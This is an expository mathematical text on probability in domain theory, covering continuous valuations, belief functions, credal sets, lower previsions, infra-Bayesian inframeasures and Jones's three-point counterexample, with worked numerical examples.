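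Goubault-Larrecq (2026), in *Just Previsions*, reviews when valuations and measures correspond. Every measure on a space restricts to a continuous valuation on the open sets if and only if every family of open sets has a countable subfamily with the same union. This condition is needed because continuous valuations must respect all directed unions, while measures must respect only countable increasing ones. Conversely, *Domain-complete and LCS-complete spaces* (2019) introduced a broad class of spaces on which every continuous valuation extends to a measure on the Borel sets. All Polish spaces and all continuous domains with a countable basis belong to this class and also satisfy the countable subfamily condition.

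*Continuous R-valuations* (2022) points out that the extension need not be unique when valuations can take infinite values. For example, a valuation that gives infinity to every nonempty open set of real numbers extends to the measure that counts the points in a set, but also to a measure that gives every single point 0. A valuation of total mass 1 has at most one extension, because two finite measures that agree on all open sets agree on all Borel sets. On the domains that matter here, such a valuation therefore contains the same information as a probability measure. Assigning probabilities only to open sets also makes the order between partial and complete beliefs easy to state.

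### Bounds on an expected value

Suppose a quantity x is uniformly distributed on [0, 1], and a reasoner wants the mean of x². She could begin by recording only which half of [0, 1] contains x, which gives a simple valuation with mass 1/2 on each of [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1]. On the lower interval, x² lies between 0 and 1/4, and on the upper one it lies between 1/4 and 1, so the mean lies between (0 + 1/4)/2 = 0.125 and (1/4 + 1)/2 = 0.625.

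Dividing each half in two gives mass 1/4 on each of four intervals. The new valuation lies above the old one because the mass on [0, 1/2] splits equally between [0, 1/4] and [1/4, 1/2], which both refine [0, 1/2], and likewise for the other half. The lower bound becomes (0 + 1/16 + 4/16 + 9/16)/4, about 0.219, and the upper bound becomes (1/16 + 4/16 + 9/16 + 1)/4, about 0.469. With 2ⁿ equal intervals, the bounds are 1/2ⁿ apart, because the upper end of each interval is the lower end of the next, so almost all the terms cancel in the difference. Only the true mean, 1/3, lies within the bounds for every n.

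Valuations have a general integral that works in this way. Let h be a Scott-continuous function from states to nonnegative numbers. The expected value of h under ν is the area under the curve that gives, for each t > 0, the probability that h exceeds t:

∫ h dν = ∫₀^∞ ν({x : h(x) > t}) dt

The sets {x : h(x) > t} are open, so ν has a value for each of them. If h sends the interval [a, b] to a², the two-interval valuation gives "h > t" probability 1/2 for t below 1/4 and 0 from there on. The area under this graph is the expected value of h, 0.125, which is a lower bound on the expected value of x². The function that sends [a, b] to 1 − b² is also Scott-continuous, and its expected value is 0.375, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. As Goubault-Larrecq notes, the integral is Scott-continuous both in h and in ν. A better approximation to the distribution can therefore only narrow the bounds,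 and in the limit they reach the expected values under the full distribution.

Edalat (2025), in *A generalisation of Henstock-Kurzweil integral to compact metric spaces*, proves that the same procedure approximates every probability measure on a compact metric space. He divides the space into finitely many disjoint pieces and puts the mass of each piece on its closure (the piece together with its boundary points). The resulting simple valuation lies below the measure, and finer divisions give higher valuations. If the diameters of the pieces shrink to 0, the supremum of these valuations is the measure. The valuations need not be way below the measure. In the four-interval example, Kirch's criterion fails because it requires the mass on [1/4, 1/2] to be strictly less than the uniform probability of the open interval (1/4, 1/2), and both are 1/4. To get approximations that are way below the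 measure, Edalat widens each piece slightly and moves a small fraction of the mass to the whole space. Widening the four intervals by 0.01 at every endpoint except 0 and 1, and moving 1% of the mass to [0, 1], loosens the bounds on the mean of x² from [0.219, 0.469] to about [0.209, 0.482].

A more familiar way to approximate the uniform distribution is to put mass 1/4 on each of the midpoints 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The mean of x² is then about 0.328, much closer to 1/3 than either bound. However, this valuation does not lie below the uniform distribution, because a short enough open interval around 1/8 has probability 1/4 under the approximation but almost none under the uniform distribution. The same argument excludes any positive mass on an exact number. The estimate is good because x² changes smoothly, but the midpoints alone give no bound on the error. The approximations therefore have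 to use intervals. *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Statistical Programming Languages* (Goubault-Larrecq, Jia and Théron, 2021) shows that, with intervals, every measure on the real line is the supremum of a countable chain of simple valuations. This includes the measure that gives each interval its length and so has infinite total mass.

The lower and upper bounds on a mean do not always converge to a single value. Consider the function that is 1 at every rational number and 0 at every irrational number. It takes both values on every interval of positive width, so the bounds on its mean under the uniform distribution remain [0, 1] however many intervals the reasoner uses. Standard integration theory gives the mean as 0, because the rational numbers together have probability 0. Knowing that x lies in an interval of positive width is never enough to determine whether x is rational, so approximating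 x by intervals never reveals the function's value at x.

### Comparison with belief functions

Statisticians had a theory of probability on incomplete answers before domain theorists did. Arthur Dempster began it in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into Dempster–Shafer theory in the 1970s. In this theory, a mass function spreads a total of 1 over the nonempty subsets of a set of possible answers. If the possible answers are true and false, mass on {true, false} represents evidence that favours neither. The belief in an event A, Bel(A), is the total mass on subsets of A, and the plausibility of A is the total mass on sets that overlap A. With 0.3 on {true}, 0.2 on {false} and 0.5 on {true, false}, the belief in "true" is 0.3 and its plausibility is 0.8.

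These are the numbers that the reasoner had with mass 0.5 on ⊥. The match is exact for any finite set of answers. The nonempty subsets, ordered by reverse inclusion, form a domain in which smaller sets carry more information and the set of all answers is ⊥. The valuations of total mass 1 on this domain are exactly the mass functions, and Bel(A) is the probability of the open set □A, the set of all nonempty subsets of A. *Distributing Retractions, Weak Distributive Laws and Applications to Monads of Hyperspaces* (2025) uses open sets of this form for compact subsets of a general space. They also appear in Edalat's approximations. Under the four-interval approximation to the uniform distribution, the belief in "x is less than 0.6" is 0.5, because two of the intervals lie entirely below 0.6. Its plausibility is 0.75, because three of them contain numbers below 0.6. The exact probability, 0.6,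 lies between the two.

However, a valuation also assigns probabilities to open sets that do not have the form □A. In the three-state domain, the open set {true, false} has probability 0.5 because it contains only the cases in which an answer has come out. In the notation of subsets, this set is the union of □{true} and □{false}, which is smaller than □{true, false}. Valuations are modular, so the probabilities of □{true} and □{false} add up to the probability of their union. Belief functions do not add up in this way. Here Bel(true) + Bel(false) is only 0.5, while the belief in "true or false" is 1 because one of the two must be correct.

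The additional open sets affect the order when there are more than two answers. For example, one of three suspects committed a crime, and two witnesses have yet to testify. The first will clear exactly one suspect, with each equally likely to be cleared, which puts mass 1/3 on each pair. The second will name the culprit with probability 1/2, with each suspect equally likely, and will otherwise know nothing, which puts mass 1/6 on each suspect and 1/2 on the set of all three. The belief in each single suspect is 0 for the first witness and 1/6 for the second, and the belief in each pair is 1/3 for both, so the second witness's belief function is at least as high for every event. The valuations are still incomparable, because the first witness is certain to clear someone and the second does so only half of the time. Comparing belief functions misses this difference because it compares only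 the resulting bounds on each event, while the stochastic order compares the reports that might arrive.

The two theories also differ on what undecided mass means. Suppose that a program prints "true" with probability 0.3 and "false" with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The probability of "true" is exactly 0.3, and 0.8 is only the probability that the program does not print "false". In Dempster–Shafer theory, one of the listed answers is assumed to be correct, so the remaining 0.5 represents ignorance about which one. Mass on ⊥ in a valuation can mean either that no answer will come or that the answer is unknown, so someone who uses a valuation to represent a belief has to specify which is meant.

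In some domains, states cannot be translated into sets of complete states. The domain of lower bounds on a number in [0, 1] has only one maximal element, the bound 1, so every state has the same set of complete states above it. A valuation can put mass 0.5 on the bound 0.4 and mass 0.5 on the bound 0.7, but a belief function defined on complete states could not distinguish between these bounds.

Dempster–Shafer theory also combines independent pieces of evidence with Dempster's rule, which need not move beliefs up in the stochastic order. The rule multiplies the masses of each pair of sets, puts the product on their intersection, discards the products whose intersection is empty and rescales the rest to total 1. If no sets conflict, all the mass moves to subsets and the result lies above both inputs. Suppose the reasoner with 0.3 on true, 0.2 on false and 0.5 on ⊥ receives independent evidence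 with 0.6 on false and 0.4 on ⊥. The rule keeps products of 0.12 on true, 0.5 on false and 0.2 on ⊥, and discards the remaining 0.18. Rescaling gives about 0.15 on true, 0.61 on false and 0.24 on ⊥. The belief in "true" has fallen by about half, along with the mass on ⊥, so the new valuation does not lie above the old one.

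## Sets of distributions as partial beliefs

After hearing from the engineer, the reasoner with the factory-made coin still had a range of possible chances of heads. Such a state is a credal set, the set of probability distributions that a reasoner has not ruled out. Most authors require a credal set to be closed, so that it contains the limits of its members, and convex, so that it contains every weighted average of its members. Unlike a valuation with mass on ⊥, which is a single incomplete distribution, a credal set contains complete distributions that the reasoner lacks the information to choose among.

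### Ordering credal sets

Ruling out distributions adds information, so credal sets are ordered by reverse inclusion, with K ⊑ L when L is a subset of K. The set of all distributions is the bottom element, and a set with one member is maximal. If there are two outcomes, a closed convex credal set is an interval of probabilities for one of them, which gives the interval domain again. With three outcomes, the distributions form a triangle, and a credal set can be any nonempty closed convex subset of it.

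Suppose a reasoner repeatedly narrows her credal set, so that K₁ ⊇ K₂ ⊇ K₃ ⊇ …. The natural limit is the intersection, which contains the distributions she never rules out, but it can be empty even when every Kₙ is nonempty. For example, if the sets need not be closed, she could learn that the chance of heads is above 0 but below 1/2, then below 1/3, and so on. Her beliefs would be consistent at every stage, but no number meets all of these conditions. Requiring closed sets does not prevent this when there are infinitely many outcomes. For an unknown whole number, the distributions that give probability 1 to "at least n" form a closed set for each n, but no distribution belongs to all of these sets.

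Compactness prevents both failures. A set is compact if, whenever a family of open sets covers it, finitely many of them also cover it. Suppose that the Kₙ are compact and that their intersection is empty. Every distribution in K₁ is then missing from some Kₙ, so the complements of the Kₙ cover K₁. Finitely many of these complements cover K₁, and because the complements grow with n, the largest of them covers K₁ by itself. The corresponding Kₙ lies inside K₁ but contains none of its members, so that Kₙ is empty. Every closed set of distributions on a finite list of outcomes is compact, and so is every closed set of distributions on [0, 1], or on any other compact metric space, under the usual notion of convergence.

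Goubault-Larrecq's *De Groot Duality and Models of Choice* sets out the general theory of compact sets ordered by reverse inclusion. For the spaces of distributions just described, the nonempty compact sets form a continuous domain in which the supremum of a directed family is its intersection. A set K is way below a set L exactly when L lies in the interior of K, which generalizes the rule for intervals that requires a gap between their endpoints on each side. If there are finitely many outcomes, the convex sets with finitely many corners, all of them distributions with rational probabilities, form a basis for the convex part of this domain.

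An upper bound of K and L is a nonempty set that lies inside both. If K and L have no member in common, they have no upper bound, and if they overlap, their least upper bound is K ∩ L. Checking sources two at a time is not enough to show that they are all compatible. In a race between horses A, B and C, suppose one expert says that A's chance of winning is at least 0.4, a second says the same of B, and a third says the same of C. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three would require a total probability of at least 1.2. With only two outcomes, checking pairs is enough, because the sets are closed intervals, and closed intervals that overlap in pairs always have a common point.

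### Lower expectations

A reasoner with a credal set K usually has no single expected value for a bet, but she can find the worst one. If h(x) is the payoff when the outcome is x, the lower expectation of h is

E(h) = the minimum, over all p in K, of the sum of p(x)h(x) over the outcomes x.

The statistician Peter Walley, who gave the theory its standard form in 1991, called such a functional a lower prevision. He interpreted E(h) as the highest price the agent would pay for the bet.

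Suppose that three forecasters give these probabilities for the race:

| Forecaster | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Nora's credal set contains these three distributions and all their weighted averages, so it is a triangle with the forecasts at its corners. Someone offers her a bet that pays 2 if A wins, 1 if B wins and nothing if C wins. Its expected value is 1.3 under forecast 1, 0.9 under forecast 2 and 0.8 under forecast 3. Any weighted average of the forecasts gives the same weighted average of these three values, so the minimum occurs at a corner, and the lower expectation is 0.8.

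Every lower expectation has four properties:

- If h pays at most as much as h′ for every outcome, then E(h) ≤ E(h′).
- E(ah) = aE(h) for every number a ≥ 0.
- E(h + c) = E(h) + c for every constant c.
- E(h + h′) ≥ E(h) + E(h′).

For a single distribution, the last property would be an equation. Nora's lower expectation is 0.2 for a bet that pays 1 if A wins and 0.5 for a bet that pays 1 if A loses, although the two bets together are certain to pay 1. The lower expectations add up to only 0.7 because the worst distribution for one bet is not the worst for the other.

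Conversely, on a finite list of outcomes, every functional with these properties is the lower expectation of exactly one closed convex set. The set consists of all distributions under which each bet h has an expected value of at least E(h). It is unique because, if a distribution q lies outside a closed convex set, some bet has a lower expected value under q than under any member. For example, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) lies outside Nora's triangle, and the bet above has an expected value of only 0.7 under it. It follows that K ⊑ L exactly when L gives every bet at least as high a lower expectation as K does. When a reasoner narrows her credal set, the price she is prepared to pay for a bet may rise but does not fall.

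Lower expectations cannot show whether a set of distributions is convex. A reasoner who knows that the chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.7 has the same lower expectation for every bet on one toss as a reasoner who also allows every chance in between. The difference matters for two tosses. The probability of two different results is 0.32 if the chance of heads is 0.2 and 0.42 if it is 0.7, but 0.5 if it is 0.5, which only the second reasoner allows. The first reasoner can keep his extra information by using a credal set for pairs of tosses, since averaging the two candidate distributions for pairs never gives a probability above 0.42.

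### Choices by an adversary and by chance

Computer scientists reached the same correspondence through programs that toss coins and leave some choices to their surroundings, such as which of two waiting tasks runs next. To guarantee that a program works, they treat these choices as the moves of an adversary. The adversary's chance of winning can depend on whether it moves before or after the coin toss. If it has to name the side on which a fair coin lands, it wins with probability 1/2 when it moves first and with certainty when it moves second. A credal set represents the case in which the adversary moves first, picking a distribution from the set before chance determines the outcome.

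Tix, Keimel and Plotkin (2004), in *Semantic Domains for Combining Probability and Non-Determinism*, developed this idea from Regina Tix's 1999 doctoral thesis, using convex sets of valuations with any total mass. Keimel and Plotkin (2016), in *Mixed Powerdomains for Probability and Nondeterminism*, did the same for valuations with a total mass of at most 1. For any continuous domain, they match each nonempty, convex, compact and upward closed set of valuations with a functional that gives each nonnegative Scott-continuous payoff its lowest expected value over the set. These functionals are exactly the Scott-continuous ones that have the second and fourth properties above and satisfy F(h + 1) ≤ F(h) + 1. An inequality replaces the equation because a valuation may leave some mass unassigned.

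A set is upward closed if it contains every valuation that lies above one of its members in the stochastic order. Adding these valuations never lowers the minimum expected value of a monotone payoff, because moving mass upward cannot reduce the payoff's expected value. For example, a valuation might put mass 0.3 on true, 0.2 on false and 0.5 on ⊥. The smallest upward-closed set that contains it includes every complete distribution in which the probability of "true" is between 0.3 and 0.8. These complete distributions also form a suitable set by themselves, which carries more information because it excludes the possibility that no answer ever comes. A bet that pays 1 for either answer and nothing for ⊥ has a lower expectation of 0.5 under the larger set and 1 under the smaller one. Sets of valuations can therefore distinguish between the two meanings of mass on ⊥, that no answer comes and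 that the answer is unknown.

The algebra breaks down if the adversary moves second. Suppose an adversary's choice can always be postponed until after a coin toss. Then choosing between x and a fair toss for y or z is the same as tossing first and then choosing between x and whichever of y or z the toss selects. Now let x itself be the fair toss for y or z. A choice between two copies of the same thing should change nothing, but applying the rule repeatedly turns the fair toss into y with probability 1/4, z with probability 1/4, and the adversary's choice between them with probability 1/2. A fair coin would therefore be equivalent to one that an adversary controls half of the time. Keimel and Plotkin prove that a theory with all of these rules has no quantitative content.

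*Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2025) studies two maps between sets and functionals. One sends a compact set of valuations to its lower expectation. The other sends a lower expectation F to the set of all valuations that give every payoff h an expected value of at least F(h). Over any continuous dcpo, both maps are Scott-continuous, so the translation also respects limits. Applying both maps to a functional returns the same functional, but applying them to a set can give a larger set. For example, the chances 0.2 and 0.7 become the whole interval between them. On suitable spaces, the two maps are inverses when restricted to convex sets. The paper also gives a basis for the functionals. Each basis element is the minimum of finitely many expected values, each using only finitely many states, so a finite list of numbers and states can describe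 each approximation.

### De Cooman's belief models

In 2005 the mathematician Gert de Cooman proposed a more general definition that covers credal sets, lower previsions and sets of sentences in logic. It starts from a complete lattice of belief models, a partial order in which every set has a supremum and an infimum. Models higher in the order commit the agent to more. Some models are coherent. The infimum of any nonempty family of coherent models must be coherent, and the top element, which represents contradiction, must not be.

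An agent's initial assessments may be incomplete. If some coherent model includes them, the infimum of all such models is the least one, and it contains exactly what the agent is committed to. In propositional logic, taking this infimum adds the logical consequences of a set of sentences. For lower previsions, it adds the prices that other prices imply. If an agent will pay 0.2 for a bet that pays 1 if A wins, and the same for B, then she should also pay 0.4 for a bet that pays 1 if either A or B wins. The definition does not require simpler models to approximate each model from below, so it describes an agent's commitments but not how she could reach them in finite steps. Its condition on infima is also half of a test, given below, for whether a collection of beliefs forms a domain.

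### From credal sets to probability intervals

A credal set gives each event a lowest and a highest probability. Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, define this interval in a way that also allows for events that are only partly specified. They represent an event by an event pair (U, V) of disjoint open sets, where U contains the cases known to be in the event and V contains the cases known to be outside it. A compact credal set K on a compact metric space then gives the interval

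[min p(U), 1 − min p(V)],

where both minima are over the distributions p in K. For Nora and the event "A wins", U is {A} and V is {B, C}, so the interval is [0.2, 1 − 0.5] = [0.2, 0.5]. If she does not know whether a win by B counts as part of the event, V shrinks to {C}, and the interval widens to [0.2, 0.8].

This map from credal sets to intervals is Scott-continuous. Suppose K₁ ⊇ K₂ ⊇ … have intersection K, and every member of K gives U a probability above t. For each n, the members of Kₙ that give U a probability of at most t form a compact set. These sets are nested, so if none were empty, they would share a member. That distribution would belong to K and give U a probability of at most t, a contradiction. So for all large enough n, every member of Kₙ gives U a probability above t. The same argument applies to V, so the intervals for the Kₙ converge to the interval for K. Edalat and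 colleagues extend the map to conditional probabilities, which raise separate problems when the evidence is only partly observed.

The width of an interval can come from the event as well as from the credal set. Suppose a reasoner knows that a quantity is exactly 0.6 and represents the event "greater than 0.6" by two open sets, the numbers above 0.6 and the numbers below it. Her credal set has only one member, which gives both sets probability 0, so her interval is [0, 1].

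The intervals for all events still do not determine the credal set. Omar knows only that each horse's chance of winning is between 0.2 and 0.5. His credal set is a hexagon whose corners are the six ways of assigning the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three horses. Nora's triangle uses three of these corners. Both have the interval [0.2, 0.5] for each horse winning and [0.5, 0.8] for each horse losing, and these cover every event except the certain and the impossible one. But Omar's set contains the distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and Nora's does not, so his lower expectation for the bet that pays 2, 1 or 0 is 0.7, while hers is 0.8. At a price of 0.75, Nora will buy the bet and Omar will not.

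Omar's hexagon corresponds to a belief function with mass 0.2 on each horse, 0.1 on each pair and 0.1 on all three. His lower expectation for a bet is the average of the worst payoffs in these seven sets, weighted by their masses. Goubault-Larrecq contrasts this average of worst cases with the worst case of several averages, which a general credal set gives. Nora has the same lower probabilities as Omar, so averaging worst cases would give 0.7 for her as well and lose the extra information in her triangle.

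That information matters when people combine their beliefs. Priya trusts three other forecasters, whose distributions are the three corners of the hexagon that Nora does not use. Her intervals are the same as Nora's, but each can learn something from the other that the intervals do not show. If both are right, the true distribution lies in both triangles, so each horse's chance must be between 0.24 and 0.45. For example, only one distribution in Nora's triangle gives A a chance of 0.5, and it is not in Priya's. The map to intervals preserves the limits of directed families, but it does not preserve the least upper bound of two credal sets when neither refines the other.

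### Why updating needs an added payoff

Infra-Bayesian theory, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed for agents whose hypotheses may all be false, generalizes credal sets. It replaces each distribution with a pair (m, b), where m is a measure whose total mass need not be 1 and b ≥ 0 is a guaranteed payoff. Each pair gives a payoff function f the value ∫ f dm + b. A set of pairs defines a functional ψ, called an inframeasure, which gives each f its lowest value over the set. A credal set is the special case in which every m has total mass 1 and every b is 0.

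The added payoff allows an agent to keep to her plans when she receives new information. Suppose that Nora already holds a ticket that pays 2 if C wins. She expects to hear whether C has lost, and if it has, she will be able to take one of two free offers. Offer X pays 1 if A has won. Offer Y pays 0.45 whether A or B has won. Before the race, the expected values of the two plans are:

| Plan | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 | Worst case |
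|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket, then X | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Ticket, then Y | 0.76 | 0.915 | 1.225 | 0.76 |

So she plans to take X. Then she hears that C has lost. If she conditions every distribution in her credal set on this news, the probability that A has won becomes 0.625, 0.286 and 0.6 at the three corners. The worst-case value of X is now about 0.286, while Y is certain to pay 0.45, so she switches to Y. She abandons her plan even though she made it for the case in which C loses.

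The infra-Bayesian update keeps the original probabilities of A and B without rescaling them, and adds the expected value of the ticket in the case that did not happen. Forecast 1 becomes a measure with 0.5 on A and 0.3 on B, and a payoff of 0.4. Forecast 2 becomes 0.2 on A and 0.5 on B with a payoff of 0.6, and forecast 3 becomes 0.3 on A and 0.2 on B with a payoff of 1. The worst-case values are again 0.8 for X and 0.76 for Y, so she keeps to her plan. If she dropped the added payoffs, the values would be 0.2 for X and 0.225 for Y, and she would switch. The payoffs differ between forecasts, so no single constant could replace them.

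The update suits an agent who wants her later choices to carry out the plan that looked best in advance. For her, a losing ticket matters to the choice between X and Y because it was a hedge, since forecast 2 is the worst one for X but makes the ticket more valuable than forecast 1 does. An agent who cares only about what can still happen has good reason to object that the ticket should not affect the choice. Rescaling would usually turn the updated functional into one that gives 0 to the payoff 0 and 1 to the payoff 1, and would not change the preference between X and Y.

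### Limits of worst cases

The original definition of an inframeasure assigns values only to bounded continuous payoffs. Domain theory also requires values for other payoffs, such as the one that equals 1 if a quantity x is greater than 0.6 and 0 otherwise. For a single distribution, the dominated convergence theorem provides these values, because if uniformly bounded functions f₁, f₂, … converge to f at every point, their expected values converge to the expected value of f.

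This theorem does not hold for lower expectations. Let K be the set of all distributions on [0, 1], so that the lower expectation of a continuous function is its minimum. Let fₙ equal 1 everywhere except in a V-shaped dip near 0, where it falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/2ⁿ and rises back to 1 at x = 2/2ⁿ. As n grows, the dip becomes narrower and moves towards 0. At any fixed x, fₙ(x) equals 1 for all large enough n, so the functions converge pointwise to the constant 1. But each fₙ has minimum 0, so the lower expectations are all 0, while the lower expectation of the limit is 1. Under the uniform distribution, the expected value of fₙ is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which does converge to 1. The lower expectation stays at 0 because the minimizing distribution can change with n, always putting all of its mass at the bottom of the dip.

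The theorem holds when the functions increase, so that f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ … at every point. The dips do not meet this condition, since f₁ equals 1/2 at x = 1/4 and f₂ equals 0 there. For a compact credal set, the proof is similar to the one for probability intervals. Suppose that the lower expectations of the fₙ never exceed t. For each n, the members of K under which fₙ has an expected value of at most t form a nonempty compact set, and these sets are nested because the functions increase. They therefore share a member. Under this distribution every fₙ has an expected value of at most t, so their limit f does too, by the ordinary monotone convergence theorem. The lower expectation of f is therefore at most t. An adversary who picks a different distribution for each function cannot break the theorem here, because compactness provides a single distribution that works against all of them. The result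 extends to general inframeasures.

Increasing limits are enough to reach the payoffs that domain theory needs. For example, the payoff for "x is greater than 0.6" is the limit of continuous functions that are 0 up to 0.6 and then rise to 1 along steeper and steeper ramps. On a metric space, the limits of increasing sequences of bounded continuous functions are exactly the Scott-continuous functions into (−∞, ∞] that are bounded below. Each of these functions gets the same value whichever increasing sequence we use to reach it. An inframeasure is also monotone, since a payoff that is higher everywhere has a higher worst case. Monotonicity and the preservation of increasing limits together amount to Scott continuity, so inframeasures are Scott-continuous without any further assumption.

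### A domain of inframeasures

These results suggest a definition that also applies when the outcomes are states of a domain. Let X be the space of outcomes. An inframeasure over X is a Scott-continuous functional ψ that takes Scott-continuous payoffs with values in [0, 1] to numbers in [0, 1] and meets three conditions:

- ψ(0) ≥ 0, where 0 is the payoff that is always 0.
- ψ(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ pψ(f) + (1 − p)ψ(g) for every p from 0 to 1 (concavity).
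- ψ(f) and ψ(g) differ by at most the largest difference between f and g at any point.

The first condition holds automatically here, but in a second version of the definition, which allows payoffs outside [0, 1], it excludes a guaranteed loss. Concavity expresses the value of hedging, since a mixture of two bets is worth at least the average of their separate values. The third condition limits the total mass of each measure to 1. Some fixed limit is necessary because the infimum of infinitely many inframeasures must also be an inframeasure. Suppose there is only one outcome, which pays x. The tangent lines to the curve √x are functionals of the form mx + b with finite slopes, but their infimum is √x, whose slope at 0 is infinite.

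To show that these functionals form a domain, we start from the larger domain D of all Scott-continuous functionals on payoffs. When X is compact and locally compact and has a countable base of open sets, the payoffs have a countable basis. It consists of the functions that take a rational value on one of countably many open sets and 0 elsewhere, together with finite maxima of such functions. The payoffs also form a bounded-complete domain, meaning a continuous domain with a bottom element in which every set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The same reasoning, applied to the domain of payoffs instead of X, shows that D is also a countably based bounded-complete domain.

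By a retraction theorem, a nonempty subset P of D is itself a countably based bounded-complete domain if it contains the supremum of each of its directed subsets and the infimum of each of its nonempty subsets, both taken in D. The proof uses the map that sends each element d of D to the least element of P above it, which is the infimum of all the elements of P above d. If no element of P lies above d, the map sends d to an extra top element, which we can remove at the end. This map fixes every element of P, and it is Scott-continuous. If d is the supremum of a directed set of elements dᵢ, then the images of the dᵢ have a supremum in P, which lies above every dᵢ and so above d. This supremum therefore lies above the image of d, and monotonicity gives the reverse inequality. A Scott-continuous map of this kind carries a basis of D to a basis of P.

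The inframeasures meet both conditions of the theorem. Directed suprema are straightforward, but infinite infima are harder because taking the lowest value for each payoff separately may produce a functional that is not Scott-continuous. The infimum in D is instead the largest Scott-continuous functional below every member of the family, and the difficult step is proving that it is concave. So the inframeasures over a countably based bounded-complete domain form another countably based bounded-complete domain. We can therefore repeat the construction to get inframeasures over inframeasures, and use it in recursive definitions of agents who model one another.

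The theorem also applies to many special kinds of inframeasure, because the same suprema and infima preserve the properties that define them. One such property, that ψ(af + c) = aψ(f) + c for a ≥ 0 whenever both payoffs are allowed, picks out the lower expectations of ordinary credal sets, so credal sets form a domain of the same kind. General inframeasures treat contradictions differently from credal sets. The functional that gives every payoff the value 1 meets all three conditions and lies above every other inframeasure, so even two incompatible credal sets have an upper bound among the inframeasures. This top element represents a guarantee of the highest payoff whatever happens, which is hardly a reasonable belief about the world.

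The theorem does not obviously cover sharp inframeasures. These have the form ψ(f) = min f(x) over a compact set S of outcomes, and each represents an agent who knows only that the outcome is in S. The infimum of a family of sharp inframeasures should correspond to the smallest compact set that contains all of their sets S. This set exists in many familiar spaces because intersections of compact sets are compact there, but in general they need not be. Goubault-Larrecq's results settle the question for bounded-complete domains. We can replace S with its upward closure without changing any minimum, and the nonempty compact upward-closed subsets of a bounded-complete domain, ordered by reverse inclusion, also form a bounded-complete domain. The question remains only for more general spaces of outcomes.

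The theorem requires X to be compact, which excludes the real line, so it does not cover credal sets of normal distributions unless we first add endpoints at −∞ and ∞. The proof also requires more than local compactness. It assumes a base of open sets, closed under finite intersections, in which each member U is contained in a compact set K(U). If U is contained in U′, then K(U) must be contained in K(U′), and every neighbourhood of a point must contain K(U) for some U containing that point. All countably based bounded-complete domains and all compact metric spaces meet this condition. The proof uses this stronger condition only to show that infinite infima are concave. Ordinary local compactness may be enough, but this remains an open question.

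## Probability over functions and the Jung–Tix problem

A reasoner can be uncertain about a rule as well as about an outcome. Suppose a device reads binary digits and answers "true" or "false", but she does not know which program it runs. She gives probability 0.6 to a program that waits for the first digit and answers "true" if it is 1 and "false" if it is 0, and probability 0.4 to a program that answers "true" without reading anything. Each program is a Scott-continuous function from strings to the domain {⊥, true, false}, so her belief is a valuation on a domain of functions. Before any digit arrives, she expects "true" with probability 0.4 and no answer (⊥) with probability 0.6. If the first digit is 0, she expects "true" with probability 0.4 and "false" with probability 0.6.

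Functions can also have beliefs as outputs. If the device tosses coins, its program is a function from strings to valuations on answers. Her method of learning is a function from records of the device's behaviour to valuations on programs. If she is unsure how someone else learns, she needs a valuation on such functions. Function spaces and valuations alternate here, and agents who model one another repeat the two constructions without end. A theory of such beliefs therefore needs one class of domains that both constructions preserve. Its domains must also be continuous if finite approximations are to determine every belief.

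### Closure under functions

The function space [D → E] consists of the Scott-continuous functions from D to E, with f ⊑ g when f(x) ⊑ g(x) for every x. A class of domains is cartesian closed when it contains a one-point domain and the product and function space of any two of its members. A function of two inputs then corresponds to a function of the first input whose output is a function of the second.

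For example, let S contain only "no answer" and, above it, "yes". The three monotone functions from S to S form a chain, which in increasing order is always "no answer", copy the input, and always "yes". There are six monotone functions from S × S to S: always "no answer", "yes" if both inputs are "yes", copy the first input, copy the second, "yes" if at least one input is "yes", and always "yes". There are also six monotone functions from S to the chain of three. The rule "yes if both inputs are yes" corresponds to the one that sends "no answer" to the function that always gives "no answer", and "yes" to the function that copies its input.

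The class of all dcpos is cartesian closed, but the class of continuous dcpos is not. One counterexample is an endless descending chain of states, s₁ ⊒ s₂ ⊒ s₃ ⊒ …, with no bottom. The chain is a continuous domain because every state in it is way below itself. Suppose f ⊑ g are functions from the chain to itself. For each n, let gₙ equal g on s₁, …, sₙ and take the value one step below f everywhere else. The functions gₙ increase to g, but none of them lies above f. So no function is way below itself or any other, and the function space is not continuous. Adding a bottom state fixes this example, but some continuous domains with a bottom also have function spaces that are not continuous.

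### Jones's three-point example

Bounded-complete domains are continuous and form a cartesian closed category, so they are the natural first candidate. Claire Jones ruled them out with a counterexample in her 1990 doctoral thesis. The counterexample, which Goubault-Larrecq (2015) recounts in *Domains XII*, has three states, 0, 1 and ⊤, where 0 and 1 are incomparable and ⊤ is above both.

We can read the states as the results of two safety checks on a device. State 0 means the first check has passed, state 1 means the second has passed, and ⊤ means both have. The valuation ½δ(0) puts mass 1/2 on state 0 and leaves the rest unassigned, so it represents the belief that the first check passes with probability at least 1/2. The valuation ½δ(1) represents the same belief about the second check. An upper bound of the two must assign probability at least 1/2 to each check passing.

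For every t from 0 to 1/2, one such upper bound has mass t on ⊤ and mass 1/2 − t on each of 0 and 1. Here t is the probability that both checks pass, which is 0 if they never pass together, 1/4 if they are independent and 1/2 if they always pass together. Raising t from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the probability that both pass but lowers the probability that at least one passes from 0.9 to 0.8, so the two upper bounds are incomparable. No least upper bound exists, because it would have to lie below all of these upper bounds. The case t = 0 would force it to have no mass on ⊤, and the case t = 1/2 would limit its total mass to 1/2. But with no mass on ⊤, it must have mass 1/2 on each of 0 and 1, for a total of 1.

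Each of these upper bounds is minimal, so there are uncountably many minimal upper bounds and no least one. This happens because the probabilities of two events do not determine how the events depend on each other. A single valuation has to specify that dependence, but a credal set, or more generally an inframeasure, can leave it open, which is why inframeasures keep bounded completeness.

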